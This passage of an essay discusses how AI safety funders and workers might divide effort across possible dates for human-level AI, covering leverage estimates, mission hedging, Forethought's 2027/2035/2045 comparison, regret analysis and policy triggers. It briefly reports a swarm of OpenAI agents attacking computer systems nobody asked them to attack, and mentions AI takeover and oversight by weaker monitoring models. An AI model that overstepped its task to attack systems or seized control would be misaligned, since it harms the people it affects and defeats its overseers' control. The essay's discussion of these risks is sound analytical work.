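The newcomer would do over four times as much good by working on late arrival, even though it is the least likely of the three and has no special leverage. So someone can reasonably expect AI to arrive early and still spend a whole career preparing for late arrival.

Choosing which date to back requires knowing what everyone else is doing, and nobody has a full list. Ord suspects that people who already work on the risks of AI do too little about late arrival, but he isn't sure, because their full portfolio is hard to see. If many funders notice the same gap and fill it separately, they can together spend too much on it. Publishing grants promptly would help. Funders who can't see each other's choices could each divide their money 60/24/16, which gives the right overall split without coordination but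 may spread small budgets too thinly to be useful.

### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Donors sometimes try to hedge by investing in AI companies, a strategy known as mission hedging. If AI progresses quickly, the shares should rise, and the donor will have more money when there is less time to prevent harm. If progress is slow, the donor will have less money but will also need it less urgently.

The strategy works only if AI shares do much better when AI arrives early and money does more good then. Suppose early arrival has a 40% chance, and a dollar does twice as much good in that case. A donor with $1 million could invest it in a broad fund, along with some borrowed money to raise the risk and expected return to the level the donor will accept. Say this produces $1.4 million on average whether AI comes early or late. Its expected value is 1.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1), or 1.96.

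If AI shares turn the $1 million into $2.1 million when AI arrives early and $0.6 million when it doesn't, their expected value is 0.4 × 2 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 2.04. They narrowly beat the broad fund, even though their average return is only $1.2 million. If the shares are less closely tied to AI progress and produce $1.5 million or $1 million instead, the average return is the same, but the expected value falls to 1.8 and the broad fund is better.

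This comparison is the core of the published argument against mission hedging. Shares in an industry follow its technical progress only loosely, and a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money can have a higher expected return at the same risk. A donor can therefore end up with more money from the broad fund even in the case the AI shares were meant to cover. The argument is weaker for donors who can't or won't borrow to invest.

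The shares could also be expensive because other investors want the same protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from the economist Chen's outline, models a sudden advance in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by 25%. In the model, AI companies' dividends more than triple while other companies' rise by 20%, so households will pay extra for AI shares beforehand.

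In the model, a 1% chance of such an advance in each period makes the price of AI shares, relative to their dividends, about double that of other shares. The premium shrinks as the risk of human extinction rises, because shares are worthless if nobody survives. The model shows how a premium could arise, but not that today's prices include one. If they do, a donor who buys AI shares is paying for insurance and should expect a lower return.

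A donor's money also probably wouldn't do more good if AI arrived early. Forethought expects AI safety donors to be fairly rich by then, because many already hold stakes in leading AI companies, and to have too little time to spend most of the money well. With logarithmic returns, if total funding tripled, each extra dollar would do a third as much good. A donor whose shares rose along with everyone else's would therefore have more money when it was least needed. Shares in today's leading companies would also be a poor investment if AI arrived later, since an AI slump could wipe out much of their value or other companies could overtake them.

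Together these points make a fairly strong case against buying AI shares as a hedge for AI safety work, especially for donors whose friends and fellow donors already own a lot of them. Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI may still expect to profit from the shares, but that is an ordinary investment judgement that needs its own evidence. Owning the shares also gives people a financial reason to hope that AI companies keep growing, which is awkward if their work may involve asking those companies to slow down.

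## Whether early or late arrival deserves extra weight

The examples of dividing effort assumed, for illustration, that work has a leverage of 1.5 if AI arrives early and 1 otherwise. People who have tried to estimate the real values disagree about their size, and even about which dates should have the higher leverage. Leverage can matter as much as the forecast. If work does three times as much good when AI arrives early, a 25% chance of early arrival deserves as much weight as the other 75%.

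In November 2020, when his own timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo asked in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* whether there were general reasons to favour plans for early or late arrival, apart from how likely each was. People still argue about most of the considerations raised then.

### Why early arrival might deserve more

If AI arrives soon, few people will be ready for it. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that each person working on AI safety would then make up a larger share of the total effort. By a later date, governments and new funders will probably have joined in. With logarithmic returns, an extra person does five times as much good in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 5,000. But neglect may not decline steadily with time. Someone answering Kokotajlo's question pointed out that after a long slump in AI, people might have stopped thinking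 about it and written off those who had warned about it.

Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Someone preparing for 2028 has a good idea which companies will be in the lead, how their models will work and who will be in government. By 2035, as Ord points out, the United States will have had two more presidential elections, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Forethought adds that many AI safety researchers now work at the leading companies or closely with them. They would have much less influence over a project run by a government, especially China's.

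Early arrival may be more dangerous too. Forethought thinks AI is more likely to seize control from humanity if its abilities rise quickly, and expects them to rise faster if it arrives early. Many of the best defences use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones, which works less well when each model is far ahead of the last. The main counterargument is that today's models learn from human writing and so gain a good understanding of human values, which some later kind of AI might lack. A long wait could also make the eventual rise faster, if chips accumulate for years before someone finds the idea that puts them to use. Forethought still thinks the risk is quite likely lower if AI arrives later.

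Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with a 5% risk. Early arrival contributes 6 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 30%) and later arrival contributes 4 (0.8 × 5%), so 60% of the danger comes from the less likely case. Delaney calls this the "firefighting" argument for giving early arrival extra weight. It appeals most to people who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall.

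### Why pessimists may prefer later dates

The danger of early arrival is a reason to work on that case only if the work can reduce the danger. Some people think that if AI comes in the next few years, almost nothing they do will prevent disaster. Delaney notes that they might do better to concentrate on later dates, where success is possible. Similarly, a card player who can win only with a particular card plays as if that card will come.

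Delaney links this argument to a logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. If the current chance of success is *q*, a little extra effort raises it by an amount proportional to *q* × (1 − *q*), which is greatest when *q* is 50%.

An optimist might give humanity a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. Multiplying the chance of success by the chance of failure gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for early arrival and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for late arrival, so extra effort does more than four times as much good if AI arrives early. A pessimist might put the chances at 5% and 40%. The products are then 0.0475 and 0.24, so extra effort does about five times as much good if AI arrives late. Although both consider early arrival more dangerous, only the optimist should give it extra weight.

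This is probably the deepest disagreement about leverage, and nobody has data to settle it. The curve is an assumption, and it doesn't show how much each kind of work moves humanity along it. It also matters whether pessimists really mean "hopeless", because a 5% chance of success deserves more of their time if a few well-placed people could double it than if nobody can change it.

### Growth, careers and politics

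A late arrival leaves time for money, people and knowledge to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of AI safety's donors and researchers, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But growth can reverse. A footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Forethought's note, puts the growth of committed money from 2015 to 2021 at 37% a year, or 24% without the money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

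With logarithmic returns, a donor whose money grows sixfold has no more influence than before if everyone else's money also grows sixfold. Compounding therefore favours later dates mainly for people who will grow faster than the field around them. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety fit that description because they are near the start of their careers. For example, a junior analyst in 2027 could be running a government office in 2040.

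The field's understanding should also improve. Forethought notes that researchers have only recently published detailed analyses of some important dangers, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup, and might find much better ways to prevent them in another decade or two. Politics could become more favourable too. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules might plan for a later one. But Ord warns that by 2035 the public may have stopped listening to people who had spent years predicting upheaval.

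### Which work can wait

A commenter on Delaney's essay gave what may be the simplest argument for concentrating on early arrival. The work has to happen now if AI is close, but little is lost by doing it later if AI is far off. So people should prepare for early arrival first, then for late arrival if AI has not arrived by then. Cotton-Barratt argued similarly in 2015 that the field might be doing too little about early arrival, even though it was relatively unlikely.

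Suppose AI will arrive in either five years or 20. If a community spends the first five years preparing only for early arrival, it will still have 15 years to prepare for the late date. If it instead splits its effort equally over those five years, early arrival gets the equivalent of two and a half years' work, while late arrival gets seventeen and a half. An even split therefore heavily favours late arrival.

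The argument fails for work that has to happen in sequence. Delaney's examples are some international agreements and the growth of a movement, which nobody can rush at the end. If a treaty needs 12 years of negotiation, ratification and inspection, and AI arrives in 15 years, diplomats who start five years from now will finish two years late, however many of them there are. A movement that doubles in size every four years will be less than half as large on any given date if it starts five years later.

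In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called this property "serial depth". He recommended that people trying to reduce the largest risks spend more of the next decade choosing a direction, improving their own abilities and helping the field grow. That decade is over, and anyone giving the same advice today has to allow for a much greater chance that AI will interrupt this preparation.

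Other long-term work can wait. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares it to space travel, where a probe launched to Alpha Centauri in 2040 would probably overtake one launched in 2025 because engines will have improved. Since AI is speeding up engineering, a software project that would take two years now might take two months if the team starts later. AI can't similarly shorten the ten years an adviser might spend earning a legislator's trust.

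Unfinished work may also have some value if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that researchers could hand half-developed theories to AI systems, which would then need less judgement about where to look. One commenter replied that short timelines still make such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Another pointed out that somebody with enough computing power must also choose to have AI continue the work. The tenfold figure is a guess, but a theory that nobody continues has no value, so the chance of handing work to AI is a better reason to continue promising long-term research than to start it.

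### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed attempt to compare leverage across dates is the research note that Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. They imagine that AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of one of three years:

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. Most governments and industries have made little use of AI, there are no binding international agreements on it, and its abilities rise rapidly.
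- **2035.** An American project is still the likeliest winner, but China has a substantial chance. Other companies may have overtaken today's leaders. AI at least as capable as that of early 2026 has had a decade to spread through the economy.
- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, which may give people time to put large numbers of human-level AI workers onto safety problems.

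Forethought then separates two ways of doing good. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 for a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. The expected value is *P* × *V*, so a person can raise either number:

- Preventing takeover is worth (increase in *P*) × *V*.
- Improving the future that follows is worth (increase in *V*) × *P*.

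Arguments about leverage usually cover only how much people can raise *P*. Forethought mainly argues that *V* may also depend on the date. Avoiding a takeover is worth less if a dictator then controls everything.

Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding the dangers in the rows above it. Each cell lists Mia Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

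| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect well or to trade between value systems | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
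| All four (*V*) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are about a quarter of Mia Taylor's, but only the ratios between dates affect leverage, and those are fairly similar. Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more if human-level AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. The 90% seems to come from an arithmetic error. Mia Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note has 0.14. Correcting this makes the advantage of 2035 over 2045 roughly 60–75%.

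### What drives the numbers

In Mia Taylor's reasoning for the top row, two trends offset each other. As the date gets later, the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over every other country falls from 85% to 55% and then 35%. The risk that such a lead ends in a coup also falls, from 22% to 10% and then 7%. Multiplying these gives a US coup risk of about 19%, then 5.5%, then 2.5%. But China's chance of a decisive lead rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and Taylor thinks half of such leads would put nearly everything under a few people's control. That adds 5, then 15, then 25 percentage points. The total changes only moderately and is lowest in 2035.

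Most of the difference between dates comes from the rows on values and reflection. Without them, arrival in 2035 would make the future worth only 4–6% more than arrival in 2027, and 8–10% more than arrival in 2045. Mia Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about reflection. China matters here too, because both authors expect an open society to be better at working out what is valuable. But MacAskill also sees a case that a state with tight control over information might protect people from dangerously persuasive ideas that AI produces.

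A reader who doubts those two rows should treat *V* as about the same for all three dates and decide on other grounds. Mia Taylor and MacAskill would probably not object much. They call the work a rough research note and say that 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had initially expected later dates to do best. They consider including *V* more important than the figures.

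### What Forethought recommends

By Forethought's figures, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on AI arriving in 2027 if they could cut the risk in that case by more than 1.5 percentage points for every point they could cut if it arrived in 2035. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced people who can start at once, but less so for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027 but might be able to hire thousands of AI researchers by 2035. It therefore advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035.

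That advice is compatible with Cook and Corlouer's conclusion that funders should spend faster, because a grant made this year to start a research institute may have most of its effect in the 2030s.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future that follows lean towards still later dates, around 2045. It expects humanity to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover by then, so their work is more likely to matter. It can't tell whether the possible improvement in *V* is larger or smaller at later dates.

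The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published the note, and it is now about one year away. Leverage doesn't keep rising for everyone as the date gets closer. A researcher who needs nine months to change jobs and another six to become useful now has almost no leverage in the 2027 scenario, while someone already in charge of safety at a leading company may have more than ever.

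### Greenblatt's reply to Ord

Ord suspects that people already working on AI's risks may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. In the strongest reply in the comments on Ord's essay, Greenblatt agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people, or at least most of the best ones, should focus on short timelines.

Part of his reason is that he forecasts a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance in under five. He also thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives early, because the problem is more neglected, the world will have changed less and the risks are greater. He sees a psychological advantage too, because people think more concretely and practically about problems that are close.

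Greenblatt's most useful argument is that work aimed at early arrival will probably remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to help less if AI comes early. Suppose work on early arrival keeps 60% of its value when the date is wrong and work on late arrival keeps 20%. If each date has a 50% chance, work on early arrival has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, against 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for work on late arrival. On these assumptions, even with equal leverage, work on early arrival is the better choice whenever early arrival is more than one-third likely.

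Those percentages are illustrative, and the real ones vary widely between projects. A method for checking AI systems' work may be useful for decades, unlike a campaign built around one president's advisers. Some preparation for early arrival can also do harm. One commenter objected that AI companies justify pushing the technology forward by arguing that it is coming soon anyway and that responsible people should be in the lead. Another replied that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for the companies' employees, who in that commenter's view have no real say in how things go. Greenblatt thinks people preparing for early arrival should consider the harm they might cause if it comes late, but he thinks this usually isn't a big problem.

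Forethought argues that a large share of effort should go into improving the future, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. Greenblatt takes this counterargument more seriously than any other; he currently disagrees with both claims but is very uncertain. If he changed his mind, he could recommend planning for a different date without changing his forecast.

### When the important decisions happen

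When weighting dates by leverage, it may be better to use the dates of the most important decisions about AI than the forecast date of a technical milestone. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Multiplier, a newsletter by staff of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, proposes this approach. Some of these decisions come before AI automates its own research, and others come years afterwards. In a conversation with the essay's author, Greenblatt endorsed placing only about 15% of the importance before 2029, although he gives full automation a 25% chance by September 2028.

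The essay then adjusts for leverage by counting effort three times as heavily if it affects decisions before 2029 and a third as heavily if it affects decisions after 2036.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

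The period after 2036 goes from the most important to the least. Almost all of that change comes from the multipliers. The author adapted them from staff answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey, and admits they may be "totally wrong".

The essay's example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Before adjusting for leverage, going straight into a job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance by the end of 2036. Taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, which is slightly better. With the leverage multipliers, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

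A multiplier well below three would still reverse the decision, because the job is the better choice as long as decisions before 2029 have more than 1.2 times the leverage of those in the following eight years. But the essay applies the same multiplier to a beginner as to the whole field, which is hard to justify. A person in their first policy job will probably have little influence on the decisions of 2027 and 2028, however urgent those are. If their leverage before 2029 is no higher than usual, the degree is still the better choice.

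### How the answer depends on the person

Delaney finds the reasons for giving early arrival extra weight slightly stronger, and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of a forecast, which is when the chance of arrival reaches 30%. That date is about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and probably around 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, mainly because people in different positions should focus on different dates even when they share a forecast.

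Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company and a 17-year-old student both think there is a 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2030. The engineer can already affect how the company tests its models, and might have three times as much leverage before 2030 as afterwards. Multiplying probability by relative leverage gives early arrival a weight of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7 for later dates. The student might have only a tenth as much leverage before 2030 as afterwards, which gives weights of 0.03 and 0.7. The student should therefore plan almost entirely for later arrival, even if they accept all the arguments that early arrival is urgent and neglected.

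A person's field matters as well as their seniority. Delaney thinks work on the internal policies of AI companies can produce results very quickly, while work on China's domestic policy, or on the policies of middle-sized powers, matters more if AI takes longer. An experienced China specialist may therefore have good reason to plan for the late 2030s while an equally experienced person at an AI company plans for next year.

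Governments are large enough to have different people prepare for different arrival dates. In the July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord argued that they should hedge against early arrival while building institutions and negotiating treaties that may take many years. A finance ministry does something similar when one team handles this year's budget and another works on pensions.

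## Choosing actions that do not depend on one date

Some actions are worth taking whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, so people who disagree about the forecast or about leverage can still agree on them. Other actions are useful only if human-level AI arrives in a particular period. A planner who separates the two kinds early has fewer decisions that depend on the date.

### Clark's two lists

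Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes a newsletter about AI research. In March 2025, Clark, in *Import AI 405*, listed four policies that he had supported because they would help on any timeline:

- building up outside organisations that measure and test AI systems;
- helping governments monitor how AI is changing the economy;
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation;
- improving security at the leading AI developers.

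Clark called these "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and wrote that the list would "almost certainly not" be enough in that case.

Clark then described three stronger measures that people would probably regret if AI came late:

- **Extreme security at AI companies.** This would make theft and sabotage harder, but it would also slow research and make the staff miserable. Companies might later abandon it and end up with weaker security.
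- **Mandatory testing by outsiders before release.** This would slow development and could provoke a backlash, like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed.
- **Loud warnings about specific misuses, or demonstrations of them.** If the misuse never happened, policymakers might ignore the next warning. The publicity might also give somebody the idea.

Even when an action on the first list makes sense for any date, whether someone supports it can depend on what they think AI will do. For example, more chips and power stations will probably bring human-level AI sooner, so someone who thinks the world needs more time could regret building them on any timeline.

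### What became of the costly measures

Eighteen months later, mandatory testing looked much less extreme. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 to require testing, independent assessments and incident reports. The same week, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the government block unsafe models.

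At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered an "early outline" of what a federal law might contain, with mandatory testing as one of five principles.

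So the industry backlash Clark feared has largely given way to requests for regulation. Testing still costs money, which a leading company can afford more easily than a start-up can, and a law passed in a hurry could outlast the reasons for it. But testing, which was on the costly list, is now considerably closer to the no-regret one.

Events also provided the demonstrations that Clark had hesitated to recommend. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's risks had become undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer.

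Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. This is a fair point about technical research, but it applies less well to governments, which could have spent the following three years hiring experts and writing rules.

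### Sorting a list of actions

A planner can sort actions in four steps.

1. Make each action specific enough to cost. "Better security" might mean background checks, or it might mean a building where nobody may carry a phone. Those could belong in different groups.
2. Choose three arrival periods, such as before 2029, 2029 to 2036, and after 2036. For each period, compare taking the action with doing nothing, and count any harm as well as wasted money.
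3. Sort by the pattern. A no-regret action beats doing nothing in all three periods. A date-dependent bet does well in one period and costs a good deal in another. A slow investment achieves little for years and then a lot.
4. Take each bet apart. Some of the work, such as drafting a rule or training inspectors, may be cheap enough to do now whatever the date.

Ord's essay for Forethought gives several examples of slow investments. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a good part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners. Ord concedes that over the next three years, most projects of this kind would achieve less than quicker ones.

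### Regret and expected value

Suppose a planner is considering one action of each kind and can take only one. The payoffs below are invented, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero.

| Action | AI early | AI middle | AI late | Largest regret | Expected value at 50%, 30%, 20% | Expected value at 60%, 25%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measure | 10 | 2 | −4 | 16 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| No-regret action | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
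| Slow investment | 0 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The "largest regret" column comes from minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for people who don't know the probabilities. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same period. If AI arrives late, the best payoff is 12, so the emergency measure has a regret of 12 − (−4) = 16. The no-regret action has regrets of 5, 1 and 7 in the three periods, and the slow investment has regrets of 10, 0 and 0. Under this rule, the best choice is the no-regret action, whose largest regret is 7.

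(The name is confusing. A "no-regret" action is always better than doing nothing, but here it is never the best choice in any period, so in Savage's sense it always carries some regret.)

Minimax regret is useful for showing how badly each choice could turn out, but it has two weaknesses. It ignores probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether early arrival has a 5% chance or a 95% chance. Its answer can also change when an option nobody wants is added. If a reckless project with payoffs of −20, 0 and 20 is added, the best late payoff becomes 20, which raises the no-regret action's largest regret to 15. The slow investment's largest regret stays at 10, so it becomes the recommended choice, even though neither action's payoffs have changed.

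Expected value does use the probabilities. If early, middle and late arrival have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the emergency measure is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4.8, just below the no-regret action's 5. If the chances are 60%, 25% and 15%, it is worth 5.9, clearly more than the no-regret action. A fairly ordinary revision of the forecast can therefore change which action has the best average result.

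### Looking for the forecasts that break a plan

A planner who doubts the probabilities can ask which ones would make the plan a mistake. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND built a method called robust decision-making around this idea. Analysts test a proposed plan against a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again.

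The table is small enough to do this by hand. Keep middle and late arrival in the same three-to-two proportion, and vary only the chance of early arrival:

- Below about 40%, the slow investment has the highest expected value.
- Between about 40% and 52%, the no-regret action does.
- Above about 52%, the emergency measure does.

So the action that looks safest is the best on average only within a band of 12 percentage points, and well-informed forecasters differ by more than that. A planner who picks it anyway should know that they are giving up some expected value for protection against a bad result, though doing so may be sensible.

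The payoffs need the same treatment. Clark thought the no-regret list would not suffice if AI came early, so perhaps the action's payoff in that case should be 2 instead of 5. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, its expected value then drops to 3.5, the lowest of the three. Its largest regret rises only to 8, so someone who relied on Savage's rule alone would still choose it, even though it has the lowest payoff in the most likely case.

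A planner who knows where a plan is weak can often fix it. If effort can be divided and payoffs scale with it, moving a sixth of the effort from the no-regret action to the slow investment cuts the largest regret from 7 to about 5.8. Mixing opposite bets isn't necessarily a good hedge, though. Splitting the effort equally between the emergency measure and the slow investment gives payoffs of 5, 4 and 4, and the no-regret action does at least as well in every period.

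In practice, policy work of this kind relies more on judgement than on a payoff table. For instance, the think tank CFG tested options for the European Union against several AI scenarios. Its *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* rates each option on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across those scenarios. One of its six most urgent actions is a unified EU capital market, which would make it easier to fund AI companies and would benefit Europe even if AI progress stalled.

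### Keeping a costly measure ready

The emergency measure does most of its damage when human-level AI turns out to be further away than expected. A planner might therefore prepare the measure, take the no-regret action in the meantime, and switch to the emergency measure only after a warning. The value of being able to switch later is called option value.

Suppose preparation reduces the total value by 1, and the emergency measure is worth 8 instead of 10 because it starts later. With a perfect warning, the planner gets 8 − 1 = 7 if AI arrives early and 5 − 1 = 4 otherwise. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected value is 5.5, which is higher than for any action in the table.

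Warnings aren't perfect, though. If this one never gives a false alarm, it has to catch at least two-thirds of early arrivals to beat the plain no-regret action. If it catches every early arrival, it can give false alarms in nearly a fifth of the other cases and still do better. Each false alarm triggers an emergency measure that isn't needed, but it does less harm if people can cancel the measure quickly.

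A trigger is an "if-then" rule under which a specified measure begins if a specified event happens. Choosing the right evidence is hard, but the rule also needs someone with the authority to declare that the event has happened, staff who can carry out the measure, and a way to end it. Without these, the rule only postpones the argument about what to do.

People will still dispute some decisions. The AI Futures Project supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still crude. The group would rather not wait for a model to cross a danger threshold. It prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure than danger.

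### Preserving governments' options

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest proposal for keeping government options open. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate well later. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that it will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build.

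The proposed measures include reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and rules that take effect only under specified conditions. Most would cost companies little. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which shows how easily such a measure can be lost.

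Winter and Bullock would let agencies update important definitions, because legislators are slow to revise a law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. (That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the comparison flatters the point a little, but the cutoff would still have dated quickly.)

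They also argue that, with stakes this high, a policy could be well worth funding even if it had a 95% chance of wasting the money. That standard is too lenient for choosing between policies. Money may be plentiful, but an agency can hire only so many people who understand advanced AI, and Congress can pass only so many bills, so a poor policy can use up the staff or votes that a better one needs.

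Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of the recommendations but worries more about abuse, which Winter and Bullock say these powers are too limited to invite. Clark replies that a determined government can usually find a more forceful use for a power than its drafters intended. Whoever holds office when the trigger is met will have the option, even if its designers would never have trusted them with it.

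A bigger difficulty is that much of this programme is slow. If a capable agency takes four years to build, one started in 2026 won't be ready by 2028. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. On short timelines, the useful measures are those that work within months, such as reporting rules, whistleblower protection and a law that is already drafted.

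Some proposals would close off options. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. If it took effect in 2026, the override would last until 2029, covering the years that people with short timelines worry about most. It could leave the country less prepared, depending on how strong the federal replacement was.

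### A later arrival meets a different world

The column for late arrival is the hardest part of a payoff table to fill in, because the world will have changed more by then. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that there were no large language models or transformers nine years before he was writing. A pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine also happened in those nine years. By 2035, AI could have a new leading method, unemployment could be in double digits, and the public could be furious about both.

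American controls on chip exports to China can help the United States if human-level AI arrives soon but hurt it if AI arrives later. The controls slow China down in the short term, but they also push it to build its own chip industry, which by 2035 would have had about 13 years to improve. According to Ord, the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

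Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be more open to plans that couldn't work today and less keen on plans that depend on the current companies and politicians. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and they should avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by 2030. Ord also suggests spending less time on the daily news about which company is ahead.

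The advice has a drawback if AI comes early, since plans for 2028 have to deal with the people who will be in power in 2028. A planner can allow for both early and later AI by asking how much of an action's benefit would survive a change of government or of leading company. Skilled staff, test methods and trust between officials would mostly survive, but a deal with one chief executive might not.

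### Convenient dates and waiting for certainty

Anyone free to pick the arrival date can justify almost any action. In the table, assuming that AI is coming early justifies the emergency measure, and assuming otherwise justifies the slow investment. Ord's mayor makes this error by treating a 20% chance of an eruption as no chance.

The simplest way to stay consistent is to write down how likely each date is before comparing actions, then use the same probabilities for every decision. A company that builds data centres on the assumption that AI will transform the economy by 2029 shouldn't tell legislators that it is too early to think about testing rules. A campaigner who says there are only two years left should be able to explain why they are launching a ten-year project.

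Waiting for certainty is a subtler error because it resembles keeping options open. Keeping an option open takes preparation: hiring the inspectors, drafting the rule and specifying what would trigger it. Someone who only waits does none of this and, in the table, would lose most of the slow investment's value, which depends on starting early.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks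 "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly affect when those capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's other research continues.

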